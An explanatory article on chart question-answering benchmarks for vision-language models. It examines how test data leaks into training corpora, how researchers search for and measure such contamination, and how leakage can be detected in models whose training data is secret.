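# Do high scores on chart benchmarks show visual reasoning or leaked test data?

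## What do chart benchmarks ask, and what counts as contamination?

Chart question answering means answering a question about a chart shown as an image. The chart might show diesel prices in three countries or the results of an opinion poll, and the question might ask for one value, a comparison between two bars, or the sum of several values. Since 2017, researchers have published large test sets for this task, usually called benchmarks, each with its own charts, questions, stored answers and scoring rule.

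Vision-language models, AI systems that take images and text as input and answer in text, now score highly on several of these benchmarks. The scores could reflect visual reasoning, which here means reaching an answer from the marks of a chart (positions, lengths, slopes, colours) and not only from its printed text. They could also reflect contamination, which is the presence of some or all of the evaluation data in a model's training data. Contamination is possible because most of the benchmarks are public files on the internet, and developers train their models on text and images from the internet.

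### How test data can enter training

A typical vision-language model has two main parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A language model, the same kind of network that runs a text chatbot, then produces an answer from those lists and the words of the question. Nothing in this design forces the model to measure the bars in a chart. Its answer depends on the image, the question, and what its weights retain from training, and the answer alone does not show how much each contributed.

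Test data can enter the training data at every stage of training. The first stage is usually text pretraining, in which the language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This stage includes no images, but Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Both Text and Images Leaked!* that the text can already contain the wording of benchmark questions. Image-text training then connects the vision encoder to the language model using pictures and the text that accompanied them online, so a chart and its caption may enter together. Some newer models learn from text and images jointly from the start, so a complete test item can enter in the first stage.

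Developers then do instruction tuning, which trains the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of questions with good answers. They often include the training portions of public benchmarks in this set. Many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and a program or another model rewards the attempts that end in the right answer. Chart questions suit this stage because their answers are short and easy to check. If a test question got into the pool of problems, the model would practise it repeatedly and be rewarded for matching the benchmark's stored answer.

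Decontamination, the removal of evaluation data from a training corpus, is hard to do thoroughly and harder for an outsider to verify. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* that developers often keep the composition of their corpora secret, and that proving that such a large corpus contains no test items would be impractical even for the developer. Training in stages makes this harder, because a search through the image data will miss a question that was in the text data.

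### From synthetic plots to charts from the web

The early benchmarks used charts that nobody had published. *FigureQA* (Kahou, Michalski and colleagues, 2017) used a program to sample numbers and plot them as bar, line, dot-line or pie charts. Each bar, line or slice is labelled with the name of its colour, such as Periwinkle. Fifteen templates generate yes-or-no questions, such as whether one line intersects another or whether a given bar is the maximum. The team discarded questions until both answers were equally common for each question type, so guessing without looking at the chart scores about 50%.

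*DVQA* (Kafle, Price and colleagues, 2018) also uses synthetic charts, but only bar charts, and allows answers other than yes and no. A program labels the bars with common nouns and gives them random values, which produces questions such as how accurate the algorithm "vice" is on the dataset "fear". Knowledge of the world does not help answer such questions. They cover the structure of the chart (how many bars?), reading a value or label, and reasoning over several bars. There are two test sets: Test-Familiar takes its labels from the same vocabulary as the training set, and Test-Novel uses 500 words that never occur in training.

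*PlotQA* (Methani, Ganguly and colleagues, 2019) introduced real data, though a program still drew the charts. The numbers come from the World Bank, government portals and similar sources and cover 841 indicators, such as fertility rates and coal production. Crowd workers wrote 7,000 questions about a sample of 1,400 plots, and the team condensed the questions into 74 templates. About 81% of PlotQA's questions have answers that appear neither in the plot nor in a small fixed list, because they are averages, ratios or other computed numbers. The charts are more realistic than DVQA's, but they also cover real-world subjects that appear in a language model's training text.

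ChartQA, the benchmark that developers have quoted most often, moved to charts that people had made for other people. Masry, Do and colleagues (2022), in *ChartQA*, collected bar, line and pie charts from the statistics portal Statista, the Pew Research Center, Our World in Data and the OECD. Crowd workers wrote 9,608 questions, and a language model generated another 23,111 from the human-written summaries that accompanied the Statista charts. Some of the generated questions had nothing to do with the picture (one asked which province includes Cape Town), so the team dropped any question whose answer did not occur in the chart's data table. As a result, the answers in the machine-generated half of the test are mostly labels or values that are already in the table.

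The human-written half is more demanding. In a sample of 300 of its questions, 43.0% required several operations such as a sum and a comparison, 10.7% referred to a visual feature such as colour or position, 33.3% did both, and 13.0% asked for a plain value. So 44% of the sample mentioned something visual, but a question can mention a visual feature without requiring a visual judgement. One sample question is "What is the value of the rightmost light blue bar?" If the bar has its value printed on it, the model only has to find the bar and copy the number. *ChartQAPro* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from an overlapping team, acknowledges that ChartQA's charts mostly carry such labels.

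ChartQA's scoring rule, relaxed accuracy, accepts a number within 5% of the stored answer and requires an exact match for text. PlotQA had used the same tolerance. This margin is sensible for estimating the height of a bar but much too wide for a year. Since 5% of 2008 is about 100, a scorer that treats years as ordinary numbers would accept 1950 when the answer is 2008. ChartQAPro keeps the margin for quantities but requires years to match exactly.

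By 2024, many suspected that these tests had become too easy or too familiar. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) responded with *CharXiv*, a set of 2,323 charts from scientific preprints posted on arXiv between January 2020 and September 2023. To keep the set visually varied, annotators looked at ten candidate figures at a time and picked one that differed from their earlier choices. Each chart has four descriptive questions, built from 19 templates, about features such as titles, axis labels and tick marks. One of the four is deliberately unanswerable, and the correct response is to say that the chart lacks the information. A fifth question, unique to the chart, requires reasoning but no specialist knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4o grades the answers as right or wrong.

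ChartQAPro (2025) widened the range of material instead, with 1,341 charts from 157 sources, including dashboards and infographics. Of its 1,948 questions, 1,081 test mathematical and visual reasoning, and the rest are conversational, multiple-choice, hypothetical or fact-checking questions. Commercial models drafted many of the questions from examples written by annotators, who then filtered and revised the drafts. For *ChartMuseum* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), thirteen researchers wrote all 1,162 questions without model drafts, spending about 20 minutes on each. The questions cover 928 images from 184 websites. The researchers required at least four possible answers to each question and avoided asking for numbers that a reader could only estimate, preferring comparisons with one clear outcome. They also labelled every question by the kind of reasoning it mainly needs. Of the 1,000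 test questions, 510 are primarily visual, 123 are primarily textual, and the others are in between.

| Benchmark | Date | Charts | Questions | Scoring | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigureQA | October 2017 | 180,000 | 2.4 million | yes or no | 100,000 training charts; the rest for validation and test |
| DVQA | January 2018 | 300,000 | 3.5 million | match with stored answer | 200,000 training charts; two test sets of 50,000 |
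| PlotQA | September 2019 | 224,377 | 28.9 million | numbers within 5% | 157,070 training, 33,650 validation, 33,657 test charts |
| ChartQA | March 2022 | 20,882 | 32,719 | numbers within 5%, exact text | 28,299 training, 1,920 validation, 2,500 test questions |
| CharXiv | June 2024 | 2,323 | 11,615 | graded by GPT-4o | 1,000 validation and 1,323 test charts |
| ChartQAPro | April 2025 | 1,341 | 1,948 | numbers within 5%, exact years, partial credit for near-matching text | one evaluation set |
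| ChartMuseum | May 2025 | 928 | 1,162 | graded by a language model | 162 development and 1,000 test questions |

A split is a portion of a benchmark with its own purpose. Developers may train on the training split and tune their settings on the validation or development split, but they should use the test split only to measure the result. Whether the answers are public matters for contamination, and benchmarks differ on this. The FigureQA team withheld its test answers, according to *Answering Questions about Data Visualizations using Efficient Bimodal Fusion* (Kafle, Shrestha and colleagues, 2019). Methani and colleagues put PlotQA up for download, and the DVQA team promised a public release. The ChartQA dataset is also public, and the evaluation toolkit EvalScope scores models directly on the dataset's test split. ChartQAPro is on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone can download ChartMuseum's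 answers and score a model on its test split.

CharXiv is the exception among the recent benchmarks because Wang and colleagues kept the answers for its 1,323 test charts private to prevent leakage. They published the answers for the 1,000 validation charts, and evaluations often use those charts instead. EvalScope runs CharXiv on the validation split by default, and the Stanford AIMS Lab compares 37 models on the same 1,000 charts. Mercor, whose leaderboard has a top CharXiv score of 95.3%, lists 5,000 public tasks, which matches the number of questions in the validation split. A CharXiv score reported without further details therefore probably comes from questions whose answers have been online since 2024.

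More realistic benchmarks are harder to replace after a leak. Kahou and colleagues released the scripts that generate FigureQA, so anyone can produce a fresh test set in an afternoon. ChartMuseum took about 400 hours of expert work, so replacing its items once they are in a training corpus would take much more effort.

### Five routes to one answer

Suppose a bar chart shows the populations of several countries in 2019, with each value printed above its bar, and the question is "Which country had more people, Nigeria or Japan?" The stored answer is Nigeria. A model can produce that answer in five ways.

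A model can judge the marks by finding the two bars and comparing their heights. A test of visual reasoning is meant to measure this skill. Tang and colleagues' definition of visual reasoning includes estimating a bar's value by lining up its top with the axis, which they call visual extraction.

Alternatively, it can read the numbers above the bars, roughly 200 million and 126 million, and compare those. Tang and colleagues class this as textual reasoning because a language model without vision could finish the task once it had the numbers. They acknowledge that their definition leaves some cases unclear. Comparing two bars is inherently visual, but a model can always convert the bars into numbers first and then reason in words.

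A model can also guess from the question. With only two candidate answers, random guessing is right half the time, and a model that has learned which answers tend to follow which wordings will do better.

A model may also answer a chart question from background knowledge, meaning facts it learned in training, even if it never saw the test item. For example, a model trained on an encyclopaedia can answer that Nigeria has more people than Japan without using the chart. Background knowledge can therefore make a score overstate visual reasoning, but it is not in itself contamination.

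Finally, the model may have been trained on this exact item and stored the answer. Memorisation means producing a stored answer instead of deriving one from the input. Park and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of a road sign and a question about the speed limit. They alter the sign so that the correct answer changes from 35 to 45. The new sign is no harder to read, but they expect a model that has memorised the original to get it wrong.

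A shortcut is any way of answering a question that avoids the skill the question is meant to test, so whether a method counts as a shortcut depends on the purpose of the test. Reading printed values is a good way to use a chart in an office, and it is a shortcut only when someone cites the resulting score as evidence that the model can compare lengths.

Researchers can design benchmarks to block some of these routes. Charts without printed values require the model to estimate them, DVQA's arbitrary labels make prior knowledge useless, and a wider range of possible answers makes guesses less likely to be right. Researchers can also measure how well a model can score by the remaining routes with a text-only baseline, which is the model's score when it is given only the question. Kahou and colleagues trained a network on the questions alone, and Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make a reasonable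 guess without seeing the chart. A high text-only baseline shows that the chart is not needed, but not whether the model guessed, used prior knowledge or recalled the answers.

Changing the chart helps only partly with this. A counterfactual chart keeps the design and the question but changes the data so that the answer is different. For example, the population chart could be redrawn with Japan's bar taller than Nigeria's. A model that uses the marks or the printed numbers should now answer Japan. A model that answers Nigeria may have memorised the item, but it may just as well be relying on what it knows about the two countries.

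### Grades of contamination

Song and colleagues formally define two kinds of contamination for a benchmark item (*x*, *i*, *y*), where *x* is the question, *i* the image and *y* the answer. In unimodal contamination, the question appears in the text pretraining data, with or without its answer. In cross-modal contamination, the image and question appear together in the multimodal training data, again with or without the answer. Both kinds require part of the benchmark itself to have leaked, so the definition leaves out several weaker forms of contamination that are probably more common for charts.

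Leaking the full triple of image, question and answer is the most serious case, because a model can learn to link the image and question to the answer. A question and answer without the image help a model nearly as much. One of ChartQA's sample questions asks which year had the most divergent opinions about Brazil's economy, and the answer is 2015. A model that has learned that pair can answer without seeing the chart. The pair is printed on the first page of the ChartQA paper, so a corpus of scientific papers will contain it even if the developer has removed the dataset's own files. A question without its answer helps much less, though it may still make the wording familiar.

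Neither of Song and colleagues' categories covers training on the image alone. A model trained on a chart without a question has not seen the test item, but it may have learned what the chart shows, particularly if a caption came with it.

Benchmark designers can do least about contamination from source charts on the web. Every chart in ChartQA was on a public website first. The machine-generated questions were also generated from Statista's summaries, so a crawl of Statista could pick up both a chart and the passage that yielded its question and answer, without touching the benchmark. CharXiv has a similar exposure. Its private test answers protect the questions, but the charts come from public papers, and the text of a paper may well state what its figures show.

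Copies of test items can also be altered, with the question reworded or translated, or the same data plotted in another style. A filter that looks for identical strings or image files will miss these copies, and the model can still learn the answer from them. ChartQA's charts are easy to replot because the team extracted the underlying data tables along with the images for three of the four sources.

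Training-split exposure means that a model has trained on a benchmark's official training set, which resembles the test set but does not contain its items. No rule forbids this, and the training split exists for that purpose. In 2022 it was the normal way to build a system for the task. Wang and colleagues note that developers of many models with public weights have continued the practice by adding the training sets of FigureQA, DVQA and ChartQA to their instruction tuning data.

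The effect on scores can still be large. In 2022, Masry and colleagues trained their system VisionTaPas on ChartQA's training split, and it scored 45.52% on the ChartQA test. When they trained it on PlotQA instead and tested it on ChartQA without further training, it scored 31.96%. Their second system, VL-T5, scored 41.56% and 20.96%. They took the drop as a sign that ChartQA is harder and more varied, which is fair, but it also shows how much a system gains from practice on charts and questions similar to those in the test. These systems were small by present standards. In a test on a model of more modern design, Song and colleagues added 2,000 training questions from ScienceQA, a school science benchmark, to the model's instruction data, and its accuracy on the ScienceQA test set rose from 61.4% to 64.3%.

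A score after exposure to the training split therefore measures only how well the model handles new charts from the same four websites, with questions in the same style. It does not show how the model would do on an unfamiliar chart in a company report, and it is not comparable with the score of a model without that exposure. Wang and colleagues suspect that such exposure explains why some models with public weights looked better than leading commercial ones on the older benchmarks, then lost far more accuracy when the charts or questions changed slightly.

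How much a leak matters should also depend on how often the model has met the item. Park and colleagues define the degree of contamination of an item *x* in a training dataset *D* as

$$\deg_D(x) = \Big(\sum_{d \in D} \mathbf{1}\{x = d\}\Big) \times n$$

The sum is the number of copies of *x* in the dataset, and *n* is the number of training epochs, or complete passes through the data. A test item that occurs four times in the dataset has a degree of 8 after two epochs. Park and colleagues assume that a higher degree makes a model more likely to memorise the item and worse at altered versions of it, though not necessarily in proportion.

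The formula measures exposure, but a model may see an item several times without retaining it. The formula also counts only exact copies, so the degree does not rise if the training data includes a reworded question, the original chart from Statista's website, or any of the 28,299 questions in ChartQA's training split. A test item with a degree of zero may therefore still be quite familiar to the model.

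## How much benchmark data is in training corpora, and how far does it raise scores?

Anyone who can download a training corpus can search it for benchmark items by comparing every training example with every test item and counting the matches. The count depends on what the search accepts as a match, and charts are harder to match correctly than photographs. The count also doesn't measure how much the matches raised a model's score. Researchers have to train models with and without the matched items to measure that.

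### Matching images

Comparing image files byte by byte would miss most copies, because resizing an image or saving it in another format changes the bytes. Researchers therefore compare vectors, lists of numbers that a neural network computes from images. A copy-detection network learns to give an image and its edited copies almost the same vector, and to give different images different vectors.

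Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025), in *FineVision*, ran a search of this kind on four open corpora. One of them was FineVision itself, a collection of 17.3 million images and 88.9 million question-answer turns that they assembled from more than 200 public datasets. They took the images of 66 public test sets from the evaluation toolkit lmms-eval and computed a vector for each with the copy-detection network SSCD. They then computed a vector for every training image and compared it with all the test vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Each training image *t* gets the score

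$$s(t) = \max_{e \in E} \frac{f(t) \cdot f(e)}{\lVert f(t) \rVert \, \lVert f(e) \rVert}$$

where *E* is the set of test images and *f* is the network that turns an image into a vector. If the score is at least 0.95, the search flags the training image as a possible copy. Someone should then look at the flagged pairs, or at a sample of them. Wiedmann and colleagues settled on 0.95 after inspecting examples, and they do not treat a flag as proof of a leak.

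A strict threshold misses many altered copies. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) measured this on 31,783 photographs. They rotated, cropped, blurred or recoloured 5,000 of them and searched for the originals using vectors from CLIP, a general-purpose image network. At a threshold of 0.95, the search matched every unaltered copy but only 16% of the altered ones. SSCD should do better because it was built to recognise copies, but the trade-off is the same for any network.

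The threshold has to be strict because there are so many comparisons. In Ramos and colleagues' test, at most about two comparisons in ten million produced a false match. Comparing FineVision's 17.3 million images with a benchmark of 1,000 charts takes 17.3 billion comparisons, which would produce about 3,600 false matches at that rate.

### Matching text

Researchers search for exact strings to find questions and answers that entered the corpus as text, which an image search cannot find. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a compressed index of about 46 terabytes of web text that can be searched for any string within seconds. To check a test question, they slide a 50-character window along it, one word at a time, and look up each window in the index. They call the question dirty if at least 80% of the windows occur in the corpus, clean if fewer than 20% do, and suspicious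 if the share is in between.

They checked 24 text benchmarks, none of them about charts. In DCLM-baseline, a large filtered web corpus, 27.7% of the sampled questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU were dirty, as were 40.1% of the reading passages from SQuAD. Newer benchmarks start out clean but turn up in later crawls. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had no dirty items in DCLM-baseline, 0.89% in a web crawl from early 2025 and 2.01% in the next crawl. For 82.6% of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline, both the question and its correct answer appeared exactly as in the benchmark. Some of the contamination came from papers and blogs that print a test item as an example, as the ChartQA paper does.

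The method suits long, distinctive questions, but chart questions are often short and generic. ChartQA's "What is the value of the rightmost light blue bar?" is 50 characters long, so it fills a single window and can only be rated completely dirty or completely clean. The search would miss a copy that had "last" instead of "rightmost". Xu and colleagues acknowledge that exact search can miss small differences in wording. It can also match unrelated text when a question is short, as when "Where do you buy vegetables?" turned up in a list of unconnected sentences.

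A text search can show that a question's wording is in the training corpus, but not that the model has seen the chart. A match means little if the question is generic. CharXiv's templated questions, for example, would fit thousands of other charts.

### Flagged images in four open corpora

Wiedmann and colleagues found that 2.15% to 3.05% of the images in three earlier open corpora matched a test image, compared with 1.02% in FineVision. For each corpus, they trained the same small vision-language model (460 million parameters) twice, once on the full corpus and once with the matching images removed. They then compared the two versions' average scores on 11 benchmarks, including ChartQA.

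| Corpus | Images | Flagged | Flagged images (approx.) | Average score, full corpus | Loss after cleaning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cauldron | 2.0 million | 3.05% | 61,000 | 38.9 | 2.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5 million | 2.15% | 54,000 | 35.9 | 2.7 |
| Cambrian-7M | 5.4 million | 2.29% | 124,000 | 44.6 | 3.7 |
| FineVision | 17.3 million | 1.02% | 176,000 | 49.6 | 1.6 |

Every model lost accuracy, but the ranking of the four corpora stayed the same. Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that contamination does not explain FineVision's lead, and the results support that conclusion.

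FineVision has the lowest rate of flagged images mainly because it is so large. Multiplying each dataset's rate by its number of images gives about 176,000 flagged images in FineVision, more than in any of the other three. The rate also does not predict how much scores fall when the flagged images are removed. The Cauldron had the highest rate, but scores fell more after Cambrian-7M was cleaned.

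These totals cover all 66 test sets and provide little information about charts. A breakdown in the paper shows that FineVision's matches are concentrated in a few benchmarks and a few source datasets. Hugging Face's *FineVision* (2025), an earlier post about the project, also reports uneven losses, with an average drop of 14.49% on the school science benchmark ScienceQA and only 1.08% on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images. The average loss across benchmarks is therefore a poor estimate of the loss on ChartQA.

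The released version of FineVision still includes the 1.02% of images that were flagged. Wiedmann and colleagues left them in because a flag does not prove contamination, and they published the search code and the test vectors so that others can filter them out.

### Why charts are hard to match

Charts cause both false matches and missed ones. Publishers such as Statista and Pew draw many charts from one template, with the same fonts, colours and layout. Two of these charts may differ only in bar lengths and a few digits, which occupy a small part of the image, so the images' vectors can be nearly identical. Wiedmann and colleagues illustrate false matches with charts from one template that had different numbers but scored just above 0.95. According to Hugging Face's post, the search flags too many images more often than too few.

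A search based on appearance can miss a real leak if someone has replotted the data in another style, or if the corpus holds only a table of the same numbers, which contains no image to compare. Similar appearance is good evidence that a photograph has been copied, but a chart question depends on the data, which such a search does not compare.

One remedy is to require both the image and the text to match. The DatologyAI team (2026), in *20/20 Vision Language Models*, used this rule to clean MAmmoTH-VL, an open training corpus from which it took about 10 million single-image samples. The team, from a company that specialises in data curation, argues that either signal misleads by itself. Many datasets reuse one image with different questions, and a question such as "What is the title of this chart?" goes with thousands of images. Its pipeline first looks for training images with a cosine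 similarity of at least 0.95 to a test image. It then measures how much of a test item's text the training document contains:

$$C(e \to t) = \frac{|N(e) \cap N(t)|}{|N(e)|}$$

Here *N*(*e*) is the set of four-word sequences in the combined text of the test question and answer, and *N*(*t*) is the corresponding set for the training document. If the test text has fewer than ten words, the sequences are three words long. By default, the pipeline removes the document if *C* is at least 0.8, though the team adjusted the thresholds for some benchmarks.

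The population question from the previous section, with its answer, is "Which country had more people, Nigeria or Japan? Nigeria". It has nine words and therefore seven three-word sequences. A training document with the same question but the answer "Japan" contains six of the seven, or 86%, so it counts as a text match. If its chart came from the same template and the images also matched, the pipeline would remove it, even though the data and the answer were different. But a document with the question "Which of Nigeria and Japan had the larger population?" and the answer "Nigeria" shares none of the seven sequences, so the pipeline would keep it even if it included an exact copy of the test chart.

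DatologyAI's pipeline checked documents against 62 evaluations and removed 0.19% of them. Wiedmann and colleagues flagged much more, from 1.02% to 3.05%, but they used different corpora and networks and a less strict rule. The DatologyAI team deliberately keeps test charts paired with different questions, and it also keeps test questions and answers that appear without their charts, though both can help a model. The team acknowledges that it also cannot remove what the language model at the core of its system memorised in earlier training.

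The team's public evaluation suite included ChartQA, and the suite for this project also included DatologyAI's *DatBench*, which has a category for chart understanding. Five benchmarks account for most of the removed documents, led by the photograph test VQA-v2 with 0.071% of the corpus and the mathematics suite MathVista with 0.064%. Some of the MathVista matches may be charts, since MathVista includes several chart benchmarks. ChartQA is not one of the five, so its matches amount to less than 0.01% of the corpus.

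In a corpus of 10 million documents, 0.01% is 1,000 documents. The ChartQA test has only 2,500 questions, so if each of those documents contained a different one, the leak would cover 40% of the test. The share of a corpus that matches a benchmark is therefore a poor measure of how much of the benchmark has leaked. Counting the test items that have a match in the corpus is more informative. Ramos and colleagues did this for photographs and found matches for up to 10% of the test images in the datasets they studied.

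### From matches to score gains

The score drops in Wiedmann and colleagues' experiment are the best available estimate of how much image overlap in open corpora raises scores, but they do not measure memorisation alone. Removing a flagged chart also removes its questions. Some flagged charts are false matches caused by a shared template, which help the model learn to read that publisher's charts without revealing any test answers. Others are real test charts with different questions from those in the test. A model may therefore do worse after cleaning because it could not memorise test answers, or because it had less practice on similar material.

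Training on questions like those in the test can change a score by a similar amount, even without leaked test items. In the ScienceQA experiment by Song and colleagues, 2,000 questions from the official training set raised accuracy by 2.9 points. FineVision also includes ScienceQA training data, so part of the large drop on that benchmark could come from losing relevant training examples. A control run would help separate this effect from leakage by removing the same number of similar images that match no test item and measuring how much accuracy falls.

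Scores also vary by chance between training runs. The DatologyAI team trained each of its models three times with different random seeds. For its 2-billion-parameter model on the uncurated corpus, the score for a single capability, such as reading charts, had an average standard deviation of 2.47 points between runs. An average over 11 benchmarks should vary less, so the consistent losses in all four corpora are probably real. But a difference of a point or two on ChartQA alone, from one pair of training runs, could easily be due to chance.

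Deciding in advance which items a model will see gives a cleaner measure of the effect of exposure. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) did this with 2,048 newly written programming tasks, half in SQL and half in Python. Each task has a gap to fill with one of four values. A private list assigns the correct value and the task does not reveal it, so a model that has not seen the list can only guess and should be right 25% of the time.

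Singh then trained two adapters, small sets of additional weights, for each model and programming language. Each adapter learned the correct values for a different half of the tasks, so every task has one adapter that has seen its answer and one that has not. The difference in accuracy between them is the effect of exposure. Task difficulty cannot explain this difference, because both adapters are compared on the same tasks. Both also trained on equal amounts of data, which removes the problem of lost practice.

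| Model | Tasks | Accuracy without exposure | Accuracy with exposure | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 |

All four gains were statistically significant. Exposure still added 3.21 to 10.31 points when Singh reworded the tasks, and 2.80 to 5.60 points when he renamed the tables and fields. Removing exact copies from a corpus would therefore not remove the whole advantage, because a model can reuse an answer it learned from one wording when the task is worded differently.

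The gains are modest considering how much training produced them. Each adapter was trained on each correct value 32 times in each of two formats. If a model has memorized a fraction *p* of the answers and guesses the rest with a one-in-four chance of being right, its accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)/4. Under that assumption, an accuracy of 35.67% means that it memorized about 14% of the answers, and 28.05% means about 4%. These fractions depend on the experimental settings, including the strength of the adapters and the randomness of the sampling, so they do not show how much a model would retain in ordinary training. The results still show that finding an item in a corpus many times is weak evidence that the model can recall it.

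LeakScale contains no images, and its results do not transfer directly to charts. Singh designed the tasks so that a model could not work out the answers, whereas a model can answer many ChartQA questions by reading the chart. Exposure to test items can only help with questions the model would otherwise get wrong, so a model that would score 85% without a leak can gain at most 15 points. Ramos and colleagues found that leaked photographs sometimes lowered scores, when the labels in the training data differed from those in the test.

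### What developers disclose

The lists of datasets in open corpora are public. FineVision includes 100,000 charts from FigureQA, 200,000 from DVQA and 157,070 from PlotQA, the same numbers as in the official training splits. It also has 28,287 ChartQA questions, twelve fewer than the ChartQA training split. Questions about charts and tables make up about 39% of all its question-answer turns, and PlotQA alone supplies 23%. Training a model on FineVision therefore means training it on the training sets of four well-known chart benchmarks. The image search counts this material only where a training image resembles a test image.

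Leaving out the official test sets is standard practice, but it does not prevent overlap. In *Different splits*, a forum thread about The Cauldron, shubhamagarwal92 asked for the validation and test portions of its source datasets. The maintainer declined, partly to avoid encouraging contamination. The Cauldron still had the highest rate of flagged images of the four corpora. Some of those flags will be false matches, and others could come from different datasets that use the same pictures.

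According to the DatologyAI team, research papers on vision-language models typically describe training data only by its size, in billions of image-text pairs. Ramos and colleagues observe that where checks for leaked images exist, the models' developers have mostly run them themselves, and have often concluded that the effect on scores was minimal. Reported rates of overlap vary widely. CLIP's developers found overlaps of up to 21.5% with some test sets, while the developers of a later open version reported 1% to 5%, using a different detector and corpus.

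Models are hard to compare when the training data is available for only some of them. The DatologyAI team cleaned the training data for all of its own models but could not do the same for the public models it compared them with. Its 2-billion-parameter model came within 1.8 points of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-2B on the team's public suite of 20 benchmarks. In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiment, cleaning lowered the scores of models trained on the three older corpora by 2.7 to 3.7 points, so a difference in contamination could be large enough to explain the 1.8-point gap. The team cannot tell whether it does without access to Qwen3-VL's training data.

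## Can leakage be detected when the training data is secret?

The developers of most leading models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it. They can still question a model and look for behaviour that suggests it has seen the test items. For example, it might complete a test question word for word, or do worse when the right answer moves from option B to option D.

To check a leakage test, researchers train a model on benchmark items and compare it with a copy that was not trained on them. Park and colleagues set three requirements for a good test. Practicality means the test needs only the model's answers, with no knowledge of its training data or of how a clean version would behave. Reliability means the test catches contaminated models whatever training method the developer used. Consistency means the signal grows with the number of times the model was trained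 on the items.

### Completing an item word for word

The most direct test is to give the model part of a benchmark item and check whether it completes the rest word for word. This works only if the model could not guess those words without having read them.

Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, measured how well this works for text. They chose 600 multiple-choice questions that a language model had answered wrongly, trained the model on 300 of them for ten epochs, and then tried to identify which ones it had been trained on. Their completion test flagged a question if the model could reproduce at least one of its answer options. They scored the test by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of leaked questions the test finds. Across four models, F1 was 82% to 88% on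 MMLU and 96% to 100% on HellaSwag, where the options are continuations of a passage.

A version that needs less computation kept only the last seven words of each question and checked whether the model still answered correctly. Its F1 ranged from 51% to 71%. Half of the questions had leaked, so flagging every question would have given an F1 of 67%.

Completion works much less well on vision-language models. Park and colleagues trained copies of two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on the test questions of MMStar and RealWorldQA, two multiple-choice benchmarks whose questions require the image. They hid the answer options and measured how much of them each model could reproduce. On MMStar, the original LLaVA scored 14.5%, while a copy trained on the questions for three epochs scored 2.9%. With Qwen2-VL, the same kind of training raised the score from 3.1% to 8.0%. Completion may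 have worked better for Hidayat and colleagues because they trained for ten epochs on predicting the text of the items, whereas instruction tuning usually trains a model only on its answer.

This test is not very informative for chart questions. The answer to a ChartQA question is often one number or word, and a model could complete many of the questions simply because their phrasing is common.

### Comparing likelihoods

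A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It tends to give higher probabilities to text it was trained on, so researchers can look for benchmark items that are unusually predictable to the model. The usual measure is perplexity, which equals 1 when the model gives every token in the text a probability of 1 and rises as the text becomes less predictable.

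Easy text also has low perplexity, and instruction tuning makes a model confident about nearly everything. Song and colleagues measured the perplexity of LLaVA-1.5-13B on samples from four benchmarks and got values between 1.44 and 1.82, so leaked items would be hard to distinguish from the rest.

Comparing an item with a rearranged version of itself removes the effect of text that is easy to predict. A benchmark's files list the answer options in one order, and a model that has never seen the files should have no preference for it. Hidayat and colleagues flagged every question for which the original order was the most probable, and detected contamination on MMLU with an F1 of 79% to 85%. A related test, which treats a low p-value as a sign of contamination, did badly on vision-language models. Park and colleagues got a p-value of 0.006 on MMStar for a Qwen2-VL model they had not contaminated,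 which most researchers would treat as strong evidence of contamination. For LLaVA, the p-value rose from 0.20 to 0.24 after three epochs of training on the test, when it should have fallen.

Many of these tests fail when the leaked questions have been reworded. In *DVD*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite mathematics and general reasoning questions by changing the names, the setting, the numbers or the order of the story, then trained text models only on the rewritten versions. Accuracy on the original questions still rose substantially, but tests based on perplexity or on the similarity of a model's outputs gave poor and unstable results. Their method samples many answers to one question and measures how much the probabilities of the least likely tokens vary between answers. They expect more variation from a contaminated model because it sometimes reproduces memorized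 material and sometimes generates a new answer. This method did better than the others, but it needs token probabilities, and they did not test it on closed models because they could not deliberately contaminate those models for a trial.

### Auditing through a commercial service

Companies that sell access to their models reveal few token probabilities or none. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, published a method that needs only the model's next token. They give the model the beginning of a document and check whether it predicts the next token correctly. Then they repeat the request with extracts from three similar documents placed in front. For position *j*, the result is

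$$\delta_j = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct with context}] - \mathbf{1}[\text{correct without context}]$$

The extracts usually help if the model has not seen the document, so δ is 1 more often than −1. If the model has memorised the document, they tend to interfere with recall. The contamination score is (1 − μ)/2, where μ is the average of the nonzero δ values. For one document from the training data, the extracts helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11, which gives a score of 0.85. For a patent text from after the model's training, they helped at 10 positions and hurt at 1, which gives a score of 0.09.

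Only about 10% of positions change, so Lau and colleagues query 16 positions per document, chosen from the wording that the document shares with the extracts. Auditing 100 documents takes at most 3,200 requests. On 11 open models with known training data, the method separated seen from unseen datasets with an average AUC of 0.95, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. Three earlier methods that also used only the model's output reached 0.56 to 0.73.

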